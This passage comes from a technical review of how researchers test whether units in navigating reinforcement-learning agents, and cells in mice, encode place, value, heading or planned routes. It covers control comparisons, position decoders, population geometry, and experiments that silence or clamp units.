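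The correlation between performance and the number of value units has the same weakness as one that pools agents from different training conditions: a setting such as network depth could separately improve performance and increase the number of value units. An agent that performs poorly may also have an irregular value map, so fewer units would match it.

Place and value can easily be confused in the mouse data. Of 5,273 cells tuned to the object's position, 22.9% matched the value map. But 17.9% would have matched if their fields had been spread evenly over the arena, because any field near the centre resembles a value map that peaks there. The excess is only about 260 cells. The evidence for policy was stronger: 17.4% of 2,090 cells matched, compared with 5.6% expected by chance.

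The 17.9% is much higher than the test's 5% significance level might suggest. Suhaimi and colleagues tested each cell by scrambling the positions on its map. Scrambling destroys the map's smoothness, and two smooth maps correlate more often than a smooth map and a scrambled one. Comparing the total with simulated place fields was therefore essential.

Suhaimi and colleagues also changed the value map by making the reward larger in one half of the reward zone. More of the agents' units then had their peak activity on that side of the arena, and the mice's cells showed a similar shift. This is good evidence that reward shapes the maps, but weaker evidence that individual units track value, because ordinary place-like units could also become denser near a large reward. Changing the reward can also alter the routes, but the researchers checked separately whether the maps reflected how often the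 object visited each position and concluded that they did not.

In another test, the controls were disconnected and the object was moved at random. Nearly all the agents' policy units lost that tuning, while the number of value units with it fell only moderately. The policy units' tuning therefore depended on the agent being in control, which a simple response to position would not explain.

### The comparisons a score needs

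No single control deals with all of these explanations.

**Shifted activity.** Shifting a unit's activity in time relative to the agent's path, as Skaggs and colleagues did, keeps both smooth but breaks the link between them. When episodes are short, researchers can instead pair the activity from one episode with the path from another. They should not align the episodes at their ends, because every successful path ends at the goal. Shuffling individual time steps would make the control too weak, since real activity changes gradually. A unit that scores above this control has activity related to position, but views, value or heading could still explain the relationship.

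**Random weights.** The fairest random-weight control feeds the trained agent's observations to networks with the same architecture and random weights, so that all the networks are scored on the same path. One random network with 16 units per layer provides too few scores, but running hundreds takes little computing time. If trained units score no higher than random ones, the score provides no evidence of learning. Higher scores show that training has changed the tuning, although the units may have learned about value instead of location. Training can also change the size of the weights, which affects how sharply units respond. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would help to control for that.

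If the goal moves and the rest of the arena stays the same, a value unit's peak should move with the goal, while a place-like unit's field should stay where it was. If the goal is an invisible platform, the agent has to be retrained before its maps can reflect the change, and units can drift during any further training. A control copy of the agent should therefore train for just as long with the goal in its old position.

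A hidden unit may score highly simply because the agent's raw observations do. To check this, researchers can map and score each input as if it were a unit, which would mean 24 extra maps in the water maze. If the wall distances score as highly as the hidden units, the network may only be passing on what the agent sees. Hidden units that keep their tuning when the view is ambiguous would be better evidence of an internal estimate of location.

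| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Water-maze study | Shortcut study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted activity | Chance and smoothing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random weights | Views and architecture | Partly, through a checkpoint at about 0 steps | Not reported; the first checkpoint comes after learning has begun |
| Moved goal | Value | Not reported; platform always in the south-east | Not reported; goal always in the top right |
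| Raw observations | Tuning already present in the input | Not reported | Not reported |

Even the earliest maps in the shortcut study come from agents that have begun to reach the goal. Opening the shortcut changes the value map without moving the goal, so comparing the two conditions could partly test whether units encode value, but Liu and Borisyuk used the comparison to measure sensitivity to landmarks.

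The water-maze study's checkpoint at about 0 steps is closer to a random-weight control, but its maps come from each agent's own behaviour, and untrained agents often barely move. A stuck agent records up to 200 steps at almost the same spot, possibly with only one heading, and the next starting position may have a very different heading. Neighbouring points on the map can then differ because the headings differ, which makes the map rougher. Once the agent starts to travel, each point combines more views, and the map may become smoother even if the units have not changed. A rise in the score after the first checkpoint could therefore come partly from better sampling.

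The replay method from the shortcut study would remove this problem, and it would work as well for single units as for whole layers. Replaying a trained water-maze agent's actions through its own step-0 network would give every unit a matched baseline without new training.

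## Spatial information spread across many units

A layer can carry accurate information about position even if none of its units has a clear place map. The information is then in the pattern of activity across the layer, and scores for single units can miss it. Researchers look for such information with decoders, which are separate models trained to estimate a quantity such as position from many units at once. They can also compare whole patterns of activity.

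### How unclear maps add up

Averaging is the simplest way to get a good position estimate from units with poor maps. Suppose the activity of each of 64 units correlates at only 0.3 with the agent's east-west position, and the rest of its activity is noise. One unit then accounts for 9% of the variation in position. If the noise is independent from unit to unit, the average of all 64 accounts for 86%, but averaging would not remove noise that the units share.

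Liu and Borisyuk suggest that something similar may happen in their shortcut agents, which have 64 units per layer. Many individual maps were noisy, but the 12 clusters had similar shapes each time the researchers repeated the sorting. The shapes came in opposite pairs, one high where the other was low, and both shapes in a pair were about equally common. A later layer could combine several noisy units of the same type, flipping the sign where necessary.

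Periodic units can also together identify a position, as in the 60-square corridor. A smaller example of what a decoder has to do is a 12-square corridor with two units whose activity is graded. Unit A's activity repeats every three squares and unit B's every four.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
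| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If A is 1, the agent could be in square 2, 5, 8 or 11. If B is 0, it could be in square 1, 5 or 9. Only square 5 fits both, and every other square also has a unique pair of values.

The choice of periods matters because units that repeat every two and every four squares would produce the same pair of values every four squares. Together they would distinguish no more squares than the four-square unit does alone. Small errors can also have large effects. If the agent is in square 5 and noise lowers A from 1 to 0, the pair of values matches square 1.

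### Reading position with a decoder

To train a decoder, researchers record a layer's activity along with the agent's true position. They fit the decoder to part of the data and measure its error on the rest. A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat y = Ah + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activities, $\hat y$ is the estimated position, and $A$ and $b$ are the weights and constants that the decoder learns. Ridge regression, a common choice, finds the values that minimise

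$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (Ah_i+b)\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert A\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty keeps the fit stable when some units are nearly inactive or duplicate each other.

In the 12-square corridor, a linear decoder has a root-mean-square error of 3.16 squares, only slightly better than the 3.45 from always guessing the middle. The position depends on the combination of A and B, but the decoder can only add a separate contribution from each. Replacing the graded units with seven on-off units, one for each level of A and one for each level of B, leaves the error at 3.16.

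Nonlinear decoders can use combinations of units' activity. *REMI* stores the layer's activity pattern for every location, then decodes location by finding the stored pattern closest to the current one. In the corridor, this method would make no errors unless the units were noisy.

The gap between linear and nonlinear decoders varies widely. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested a 2026 reproduction of a model that learns to predict the consequences of actions in two connected rooms. Ridge regression recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977, and a small neural network reached 0.9994. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a much larger gap for language models moving around a grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear decoder identified the contents of 39.1% of the cells, and a nonlinear one identified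 75.7%.

A decoding error should be compared with a baseline, which depends on where the agent goes. If an agent covers the 300-by-300 water maze evenly, always guessing the centre gives a root-mean-square error of 122. If it stays within a 100-by-100 corner, always guessing the middle of that corner gives an error of 41. A decoder with an error of 60 would be informative in the first case, but worse than a constant guess in the second.

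### ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied decoders to agents in ForageWorld, a much larger environment than the water maze. An agent starts at the centre of a 96-by-96 grid and sees only the 9-by-11 block of tiles around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out and recover slowly, so the agent has to move between them. Every episode has a new layout.

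The agents learned by PPO and had a recurrent layer of 512 units. The main version also had the auxiliary task of predicting its position relative to the starting point. The researchers froze the trained networks, ran them in new arenas and fitted a separate ridge decoder for each time offset. Each decoder used the layer's current activity to estimate the agent's east-west and north-south position, relative to the start, that many steps earlier or later.

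#### Why the split matters

The researchers trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project that uses an LSTM instead, shows that a random split can give misleadingly good results. When the time steps of one episode were split at random, the decoder seemed to predict the agent's position almost perfectly within 10 steps and very well even 1,000 steps into the past or future.

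That is implausible, and it happens because activity and position both change gradually. Nearly every test step has training steps just before and after it, so the decoder can estimate roughly when a pattern occurred and fill in the position from those neighbouring steps. Training on 30 episodes made this harder, but the error at 1,000 steps remained too low. The error at long offsets approached the baseline only after Berg also split each episode chronologically.

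Splitting by whole episodes is stricter still, because the decoder is tested on episodes it was not trained on. *ALER* (2026) does this when decoding cues from an agent's memory. For navigation, it would also keep the decoder from relying on features specific to one arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues addressed this by varying the number of arenas and found that a single decoder worked across many of them.

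#### Position now, position later

The decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average displacement for offsets of up to 50–100 steps in both directions. Accuracy improved during training. Berg reports that the error levelled off at about 10 tiles. The agent can see only four or five tiles in each direction, so an error of that size could easily leave a food patch out of view.

Position relative to the start, measured along the arena's fixed axes (an allocentric frame), was decodable, but decoding of position relative to the agent itself (an egocentric frame) stayed at chance. The auxiliary task had trained the layer to supply allocentric position. Without that task, allocentric decoding also fell to chance, so these agents did not develop a linearly decodable position from reward alone.

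In an article with the same title as the study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning. A simpler explanation is that an agent's current position already predicts where it will be soon. Suppose an agent is typically 30 tiles from the start and moves 10 tiles in 50 steps. A decoder that recovers the current position exactly and outputs it as the future position has an error of 10 tiles, while a baseline that always predicts the starting point has an error of about 30. The decoder would easily beat the baseline without any information about a plan.

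Decoding the agent's displacement from its current position, instead of its future position, removes this advantage. When Berg tried this, the error for future movements was mostly no better than the baseline. The decoder did slightly better for the previous 20 steps, which suggests some memory of where the agent had just been. Successful decoding of future positions is therefore not good evidence that the agents plan, though they may still plan in a form that a linear decoder cannot read.

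To check how widely the information was spread, Berg ranked units by their contribution to the position estimate, calculated by multiplying a unit's decoder weight by how much its activity varies. The top 50 units gave almost the same accuracy as all 512, while the bottom 50 did no better than chance. Position could therefore be decoded from a fairly small group of units in this agent, which had lost 90% of its connections to pruning during training. In Luo and colleagues' object-recognition networks, by contrast, removing the most spatial units barely reduced decoding accuracy.

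### What successful decoding leaves open

Decodable information may have no effect on navigation. In ForageWorld, the auxiliary output depends on position whether or not the policy uses it. Agents trained without the auxiliary task performed as well in small arenas, so linearly decodable position was not necessary there. They did worse in large arenas, which is consistent with position being useful, but the extra training signal could have helped in some other way.

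A flexible decoder may also calculate the position itself. The water-maze agent's 12 wall distances often contain enough information to calculate where it could be. If a layer only passed those distances on, a powerful decoder could learn the geometry and output an accurate position that the agent never calculated. Likewise, the nonlinear decoder's higher score in the language-model result could mean that the model stores a map in a complicated form, or that the decoder assembles one from simpler information.

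The controls with raw observations and random weights also work for decoders, and would show how much the trained layer adds. Linear decoders are less prone to this problem, and they have a natural interpretation because the network's next layer also begins by computing weighted sums. But information that a linear decoder misses may still be available to the network. In the water-maze agents, the recurrent layer feeds two further layers in each branch, which could combine units nonlinearly.

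A decoder can also fail because the information takes a different form in its training and test conditions. In *ALER*, a decoder for the previous cue scored only 0.52 when transferred from one interval length to another, while a decoder trained at length 50 scored 0.98. The memory still held the cue, but the transferred decoder's weights no longer fitted. A position decoder trained only on short episodes could fail on long ones for the same reason.

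### Separating two routes

In the shortcut study, Liu and Borisyuk instead began with UMAP, which plots patterns of activity as points on a flat map and keeps similar patterns close together as far as possible. Each point represented the activity of all 64 recurrent units at one time step. They sorted the points into four clusters and looked up where the agent had been for the points in each cluster.

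In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched different parts of a journey. The clearest division was between steps inside the corridor and steps below it. Steps on the way to the long entrance also often fell into different clusters from steps on the way to the shortcut, even where the two routes passed through similar locations.

To measure this separation, the researchers grouped the steps below the corridor by the route the agent went on to take. They called the groups pre-entrance and pre-shortcut. They then compared the groups with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each pattern in the smaller group with a different pattern in the larger one so that the total distance is as small as possible:

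$$W = \frac{1}{ND}\min_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the paired patterns, $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the largest distance between any two patterns in the recording. The calculation uses all 64 units, so distortions in the flat map do not affect it.

The separation rose steadily during training and was higher in agents that used the shortcut more. Among the pairs of groups that Liu and Borisyuk compared, this pair's separation increased most and correlated most strongly with shortcut use. They concluded that the layer encodes the agent's intended route as well as its location.

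The agent's behaviour could produce part of this rise. A skilled agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open and the long route otherwise, so it sees the pink wall before only one of the routes. A less skilled agent often takes the long route even when the shortcut is open, so the views in its two groups are more alike.

The score also depends on group size. Each pattern can be paired only once and leftover patterns in the larger group do not count, so a small group can pair with only the closest matches. Suppose one group has patterns at 0 and 10 on some scale. If the other group has one pattern, at 0, the average distance is 0. If it has two patterns at 0, one of them must pair with the pattern at 10, and the average rises to 5. An agent that rarely takes the shortcut has a small pre-shortcut group, which grows as the agent improves, so the score can rise even if the network stays the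 same.

#### Replaying one agent's actions

In Liu and Borisyuk's checks, the separation kept rising in agents trained with a 0.8 probability of an open shortcut, even after their shortcut use had levelled off at about 90%. It also rose with shortcut use when the researchers included only open episodes, which had no pink wall.

In the strongest check, the replay control, the researchers chose an agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time. Each network then had the same views and the same number of steps in each group, so neither the views nor the step counts could explain a change during training. The separation still increased, which is good evidence that training changed how the layer responded to the two routes.

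It is weaker evidence of planning. During a replay, the original agent's choices determine the route, so the other networks' plans cannot determine which group a step belongs to. The two routes also differ in the positions, headings and recent views that lead up to them, and a network could use those differences to separate them. Comparing only steps with the same position and heading would be a stricter test, though the agent's recent views could still differ.

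Liu and Borisyuk's warning about weakened or hidden representations is also plausible. Training shapes a network's activity together with its own policy, and another agent's route may put the network in situations it rarely meets. Activity related to an agent's next action could also disappear from the results when the agent doesn't choose that action itself.

Liu and Borisyuk also related the population measure to a score for single units. Units with a landmark sensitivity above 20 separated the two routes better than the rest, even in open episodes, where the landmark was absent. They suggest that these units may be generally important for advanced navigation. The two measures may agree partly because differences between routes can also raise landmark sensitivity.

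### Decoding a periodic code

Decoders can succeed on periodic codes that give single-unit scores of zero. Suppose a layer has four units that respond to heading $\theta$, with activities $1+\cos2\theta$, $1+\sin2\theta$, $1+\cos3\theta$ and $1+\sin3\theta$. Every unit has two or three evenly spaced peaks, so its mean resultant length and its direction representation score are both zero. Together, the four units fix the heading exactly. After subtracting 1 from each activity, we can use

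$$\cos\theta=\cos3\theta\cos2\theta+\sin3\theta\sin2\theta$$

$$\sin\theta=\sin3\theta\cos2\theta-\cos3\theta\sin2\theta$$

A decoder has to multiply activities to use these formulas. A linear decoder for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ would do no better than a constant guess, because neither is correlated with the activity of any of the four units when headings are evenly sampled. A study that relied on linear decoding and the usual heading scores would therefore miss this code, even though it specifies heading perfectly.

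Even a suitable decoder would not reveal that the code is periodic, because it could reach the same accuracy with ordinary single-peaked units. A large advantage for nonlinear decoding suggests that the information is not in a simple form, but many nonperiodic codes would also produce that advantage. Identifying the form requires examining the maps, for example with grid scores or the Fourier components of heading curves.

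Some of Berg's agents had added modules of simulated grid cells, in which a bump of activity moved as the agent moved. The modules passed their output to the LSTM, but adding them did not improve linear decoding of position from the LSTM. Berg notes that the LSTM could contain the information in a nonlinear form. The thesis does not report decoding position from the modules themselves, which would show how much information about position they contained.

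In one version, where training could adjust each module's spacing freely, the modules may have had little spatial information to pass on. They ended up with short, similar periods, and their peaks coincided in several parts of the arena. Berg concluded that the modules' combined activity could not identify a unique position.

### Rings and tori

Another way to study a population is to treat each pattern of activity as a point and examine the shape the points form. As an animal turns through a full circle, the activity of its head-direction cells traces a ring. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, reports that equal distances along this ring correspond to equal changes in heading, and that the ring keeps its shape during REM sleep. The four periodic heading units above would also trace a closed loop, although their individual scores are zero.

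One trip around a ring may not equal one full turn of the agent. The first two of those units would form a ring by themselves, but their joint activity would go around it twice per turn, so opposite headings would share a point. Researchers have to label the points with the true heading to see how many trips make up a turn.

The joint activity of a module of grid cells should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity repeats after one lattice step in either of two directions, and joining both pairs of opposite edges of the repeating tile makes a torus. A torus has two independent loops and one cavity, which persistent homology can detect. This method treats each activity pattern as a point, links points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when loops and cavities appear and disappear. Features that last over a wide range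 of distances are less likely to be noise.

A hollow sphere with two separate loops attached has the same counts as a torus, so those counts alone do not prove that the shape is a torus. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) adds a test of how the loops fit together and confirms a torus in 17 of 27 sets of recordings from animal grid-cell modules.

Researchers have applied similar methods to artificial networks that learned to track position. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) found activity arranged on a torus, with a ring along each of the lattice's three main directions. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) used persistent homology to look for tori in trained recurrent networks. These networks learned path integration rather than navigation from reward.

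*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* studies something closer to a navigating agent, which moved through a branching maze of 127 locations while learning to predict the next location and the chance of reward. It chose actions either to gain information or to reach places where it predicted reward. Across 30 random seeds, agents that explored more had activity patterns that followed depth in the maze more closely and changed more smoothly along a path. Agents that more often pursued reward visited less of the maze and had less organised activity.

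Agents that mostly explored but occasionally pursued reward reached it faster than purely exploratory agents, even though pure exploration produced more orderly spatial organisation.

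## What happens when high-scoring units are disrupted

A layer can contain accurate information about position that the agent never uses. Researchers can test whether a simulated agent uses this information by disrupting chosen units and running the agent from the same starting points with and without the disruption.

Worse performance alone does not show that the units help with navigation, because damage to any large part of a network can make it fail. In an extreme case from *From Text to Space* (2025), a language model moved around a grid described in text. Silencing all the units whose activity correlated with correct moves in one text format disrupted the model's ability to write coherent output, so the test could not show that the units were used for navigation.

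Disrupting other units for comparison helps to rule out general damage as the cause of any impairment. Ideally, the comparison units match the high-scoring units in number, activity and connectivity to the next layer, and differ only in their spatial scores.

Predicting a particular mistake also helps. Suppose a group of units in a water-maze agent supplies its heading to later layers, and we replace their activity with what it would be if the agent faced 90 degrees further clockwise. An agent trying to swim south-east should then swim north-east. Few kinds of damage would make it miss by 90 degrees in a chosen direction, though many would make it slower.

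### Ways to disrupt a unit

| Disruption | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing the unit (setting its activity to zero) | The unit's whole output | Zero may be far outside the unit's normal range |
| Holding it at its average | Variation with place, heading or anything else | The unit may rarely have that value |
| Scrambling its outgoing weights | The match between the unit and the units it feeds | The next layer receives misleading signals |
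| Clamping it to its value at another place | The link with the agent's true position | The value may conflict with the rest of the network |

Silencing a unit, which means setting its activity to zero, is the simplest method but can exaggerate the unit's importance. If a unit's activity always stays between 4.5 and 5.5, it normally varies by at most 1, but silencing lowers it by about 5. The agent may then fail even if the unit's normal variation had no effect on the agent's route. Holding the unit at 5 would avoid this problem.

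### Scrambling the most and least informative units

Lin and colleagues tested spatial information in this way. Their agent learned to reach an invisible reward in a maze of 19 by 19 tiles, with walls on about 15% of them. The walls stayed in place between episodes. They all had the same texture, so views from distant parts of the maze could look alike. The agent saw the maze through a first-person camera and could take up to 900 actions, each lasting eight video frames, to reach the goal.

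A pretrained image network supplied 16 visual features, with thresholds set so high that they were active only about 2.5% of the time. Each active feature started a signal down its own chain of 71 memory units. The designers fixed these chains, and training adjusted the connections into and out of them. All 1,136 memory units fed a layer of 128 units, followed by a second layer of 128 and then the actor and critic outputs.

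Lin and colleagues ranked the units in the first 128-unit layer by spatial information and permuted the outgoing weights of 32 units at a time. The agent still reached the goal in every episode, in 1,065 frames on average, when they permuted the weights of the 32 lowest-scoring units. Success fell by 4.9% and the average path grew to 2,794 frames when they did the same to the 32 highest-scoring units.

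Path length shows the damage much more clearly than success rate. The agent usually found the goal, but took well over twice as long. Even if every failed episode counted as the full 7,200 frames, the successful episodes would still average about 2,570.

Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe the agent's spatial phenomena as "causal to performance". Their experiment shows that the high-scoring group affects navigation. It also rules out the possibility that these units serve only the critic, because the critic has no role in choosing actions after training.

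It is less clear that the group matters because of its spatial tuning. Lin and colleagues' version of spatial information grows with a unit's activity, so the highest-scoring units may be the most active ones. A unit that is silent everywhere scores zero, and scrambling its outgoing weights has no effect. If many of the 32 lowest-scoring units were nearly silent, scrambling their weights would have had little effect for that reason alone.

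A better comparison would scramble 32 units with the same average activity but less spatial tuning. Lin and colleagues report neither that comparison nor one with 32 randomly chosen units. They also report only averages, not the spread across trained networks or permutations.

### Good navigation without place fields

The same study shows that an agent can navigate well without localised place fields. Lin and colleagues replaced the chains with an LSTM and tested both designs with sparse visual input and with dense input, which had no thresholds to silence weak features. The table gives average success rates.

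| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chains | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The LSTM agent with dense input had the highest average success rate, although its units' place maps had no localised fields. It also took more varied routes. Lin and colleagues compare its behaviour to a visual search, and the chain agent's behaviour to navigation from memory.

Place fields are therefore not necessary for solving this maze. This is consistent with the scrambling result, because one agent can depend on units that another would not need. The LSTM may also have represented position in a less localised form. Its overall activity patterns became more closely related to distance in the maze during training, though more so in some directions than others.

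### Clamping an agent's internal position

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested a more specific prediction. Their agent moved along a track 200 units long and earned a reward by stopping between 95 and 105. At each step it chose to stop or go, and its speed varied randomly. On half the trials, a cue signalled that it was in the reward zone. On the other half, it had to work out its location by adding up its speed over time. The agent received no images, so its location tuning could not have come from similar views.

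The main network had 512 recurrent units. Hawes and Nolan summarised their activity with principal components, which are weighted combinations of all the units. The first component captures the most variation in activity, and each later one captures the most of what remains. The first two components traced a loop as the agent moved along the track, and a decoder could read the agent's location from them.

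If $h$ is the current activity of all the units, $\bar h$ its average and $v_k$ the pattern of weights for component $k$, the value of that component is

$$c_k = v_k\cdot(h-\bar h)$$

The researchers replaced some of these values with chosen ones, $c'_k$, and converted the result back into unit activity:

$$h' = \bar h + \sum_k c'_k v_k$$

They did this at every time step, and both the later layers and the recurrent memory received the altered activity.

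When the first two components were clamped to values from parts of the track far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere. With values from the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. On cued trials, the agent responded to the cue only when the clamped values came from near the reward zone.

This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the agent did what it would normally have done at the clamped location. But the components might represent closeness to the reward instead of location. The track had only one reward zone, so both explanations predict that the agent will stop when the components have their reward-zone values.

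An earlier experiment makes this alternative more plausible. *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory* (Hawes, 2024) describes an agent whose reward location depended on a context signal. The network used the same loop of activity in every context, but the context changed how strongly the agent's speed moved activity towards the loop's reward zone, so the same point on the loop could correspond to different places on the track. Hawes also reports transplanting a memory of the reward location from one context to another, which is good evidence that the mechanism controls where the agent stops.

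### Useful activity with little location information

In the 2026 study, the first four components of the network's activity were enough to track location, but the agent needed 15 to earn more than 99% of the reward. A researcher who studied only the components with the most location information would have missed the sixth, which explained only 4.1% of the variation in activity. Clamping it to zero barely affected location decoding but reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%.

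Hawes and Nolan found a similar result in the network's connections. They split the matrix of recurrent weights into 512 simpler parts, called modes. Activity in the two strongest modes closely followed location. Weaker modes carried less information about location, and some carried more about speed. With only the five strongest modes, the agent still earned over 75% of the reward at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%.

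The weaker modes corrected errors. When the researchers changed the agent's speed for a single step, activity in the first two modes departed from the values for the true location, then returned to them on the next step. When only two modes were left in the network, the error remained.

The researchers also trained an agent in a two-dimensional maze, where it could move in eight compass directions or stop. They removed modes from this agent but did not report clamping its location components. With 64 modes, the agent earned the full reward but took much less efficient routes, especially without a cue. As in Lin and colleagues' maze, measuring only success would have missed most of the damage.

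### Similar tuning, different effects

Hawes and Nolan also measured the influence of single units on the track. They silenced a unit's connections to the rest of the recurrent layer, left its connections to the output layers intact, and ran the network at constant speed. The unit's displacement score was how far silencing these connections moved the point where the agent was most likely to stop. The score cannot detect a unit that makes stopping less likely everywhere without moving that point, so they examined the peak stopping probability separately.

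Many of the units that contributed to the first two principal components became steadily more or less active along the track. Units with similar activity profiles could have very different effects on behaviour. The researchers could reliably shift the stopping point by changing the output of the eight units (1.6% of the layer) they chose by displacement score, but had to change more units when they chose them by their contribution to a principal component.

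In one test, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units whose activity correlated most strongly with location and silenced the eight with the higher displacement scores and, separately, the eight with the lower ones. All 16 would count as strongly spatial, but they conclude that a unit's influence on stopping diverges from its spatial tuning. They repeated the comparison with the ten units that contributed most to the second component, in groups of five.

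These comparisons are partly circular, because the displacement score itself measures what happens when a unit is silenced. The outcome was still not guaranteed, because the score comes from silencing one unit at a time at constant speed, whereas the test silenced several units together while the agent moved freely. Effects that add up in one setting could cancel in the other.

We should also expect any imperfect score to have some trouble ranking the top units. Suppose location correlation and influence on behaviour had a correlation of 0.7 across all 512 units, with both following a bell curve. Among the 16 units with the highest location correlations, that figure would fall to about 0.32, because their scores would be so similar. The score could help find useful units in the whole layer but be of little use for identifying which of the top 16 matters most.

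The two studies are compatible because Lin and colleagues compared the highest-scoring quarter of a layer's units with the lowest-scoring quarter, while Hawes and Nolan compared units within the top 3%. The studies also used different scores. Together they suggest using a spatial score to make a shortlist, then disrupting the units on it to find out which ones matter.

### High grid scores and random units

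High-scoring units can also prove unimportant as a group. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, trained a network of 4,096 recurrent units to track its position in three simulated environments. It learned from correct answers rather than from reward.

The researchers identified 604 units whose joint activity formed a torus, as it does in a grid-cell module. Most of these units had striped maps instead of triangular lattices. Only 56 units in this group were among the 604 with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 expected by chance.

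Removing units with high grid scores increased the network's position error by about as much as removing random units. Removing the units that formed the torus did much more damage. When 200 of them were removed, the torus broke down and the network could barely track its position. Removing 200 random units did not break down the torus.

Removing enough high-scoring grid units harmed the network. Without the comparison with randomly chosen units, this could have looked like evidence that the network relied on the high-scoring ones. Lin and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because they compared their top units only with the bottom ones.

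The grid-like units may have had a function even though removing them had a small effect. Chu's *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* describes a network in which velocity information first reaches the striped units. Striped and grid-like units then track position together, and the grid-like units output the result. If Schøyen and colleagues' network worked similarly, removing striped units would damage an early step, while other units might make up for the loss of some grid-like ones.

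### Backup units and abnormal activity

Backup units can hide a unit's importance. Suppose a later unit responds to whichever of two identical place-like units is more active. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, but silencing both removes the signal. Researchers who silenced one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Silencing larger groups avoids this mistake but is more likely to damage the network generally.

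Recurrent networks can also recover from a brief disruption. Hawes and Nolan's network corrected a one-step error in its location signal on the next step, so a test that changed the signal only once could easily have shown no effect on behaviour. Clamping the signal for the whole episode prevents this recovery.

The effect of disrupting a unit also depends on the test conditions. On the track, clamping the third component, which carried information about speed, had little effect at familiar speeds but impaired the agent when the range of speeds changed. So a unit that seems unnecessary in a familiar arena might still be important in a new one.

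A disruption can also push a network into states that never occur naturally. To check whether clamping the sixth component to zero did this, Hawes and Nolan compared the resulting activity with normal activity. Single units stayed within their usual range, and the location loop kept its shape. By contrast, increasing all the recurrent weights by 10% pushed activity far outside the loop and cut reward to 12.8%. The failure after clamping is therefore unlikely to have come from highly abnormal activity.

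This check is less reassuring for the location clamps. Holding the first two components at their reward-zone values while the others follow the agent along the track may produce a combination the network has never encountered, even if every unit is within its normal range. The agent's behaviour is some reassurance, because it changed as predicted instead of becoming erratic.

Results from a single network may not generalise. Hawes and Nolan focused on one representative network, but they trained 162 networks with different sizes, architectures and random seeds. They repeated the tests that set components to zero in 92 successfully trained networks and found similar results. The clamps to particular track locations and the comparison within the top 16 units come from the representative network, so the evidence for those findings is narrower.

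### A test for the water-maze agents

Liu and Borisyuk did not disrupt any units. As a follow-up, they propose reusing a trained network's frozen early layers in a new agent, but this would not show whether the original agent depends on its units.

These networks are small enough to test the effect of disrupting every unit and every pair of units. The recorded layer has 16 units, which form 120 pairs. Holding each unit, and then each pair, at its average activity for 100 episodes would take at most 2.7 million time steps, fewer than the 3 million used to train one agent. The single-unit tests would show which units affect the agent's route, and the pair tests would reveal some cases where one unit compensates for the disruption of another.

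Researchers could then compare the effect of disrupting each unit with the unit's spatial and direction scores. With 16 units from one agent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so they would need to repeat the test in several agents. The comparison would be most useful for agents with auxiliary tasks, because a unit used only for the auxiliary prediction could have a high score even though holding it at its average would leave the agent's route unchanged.
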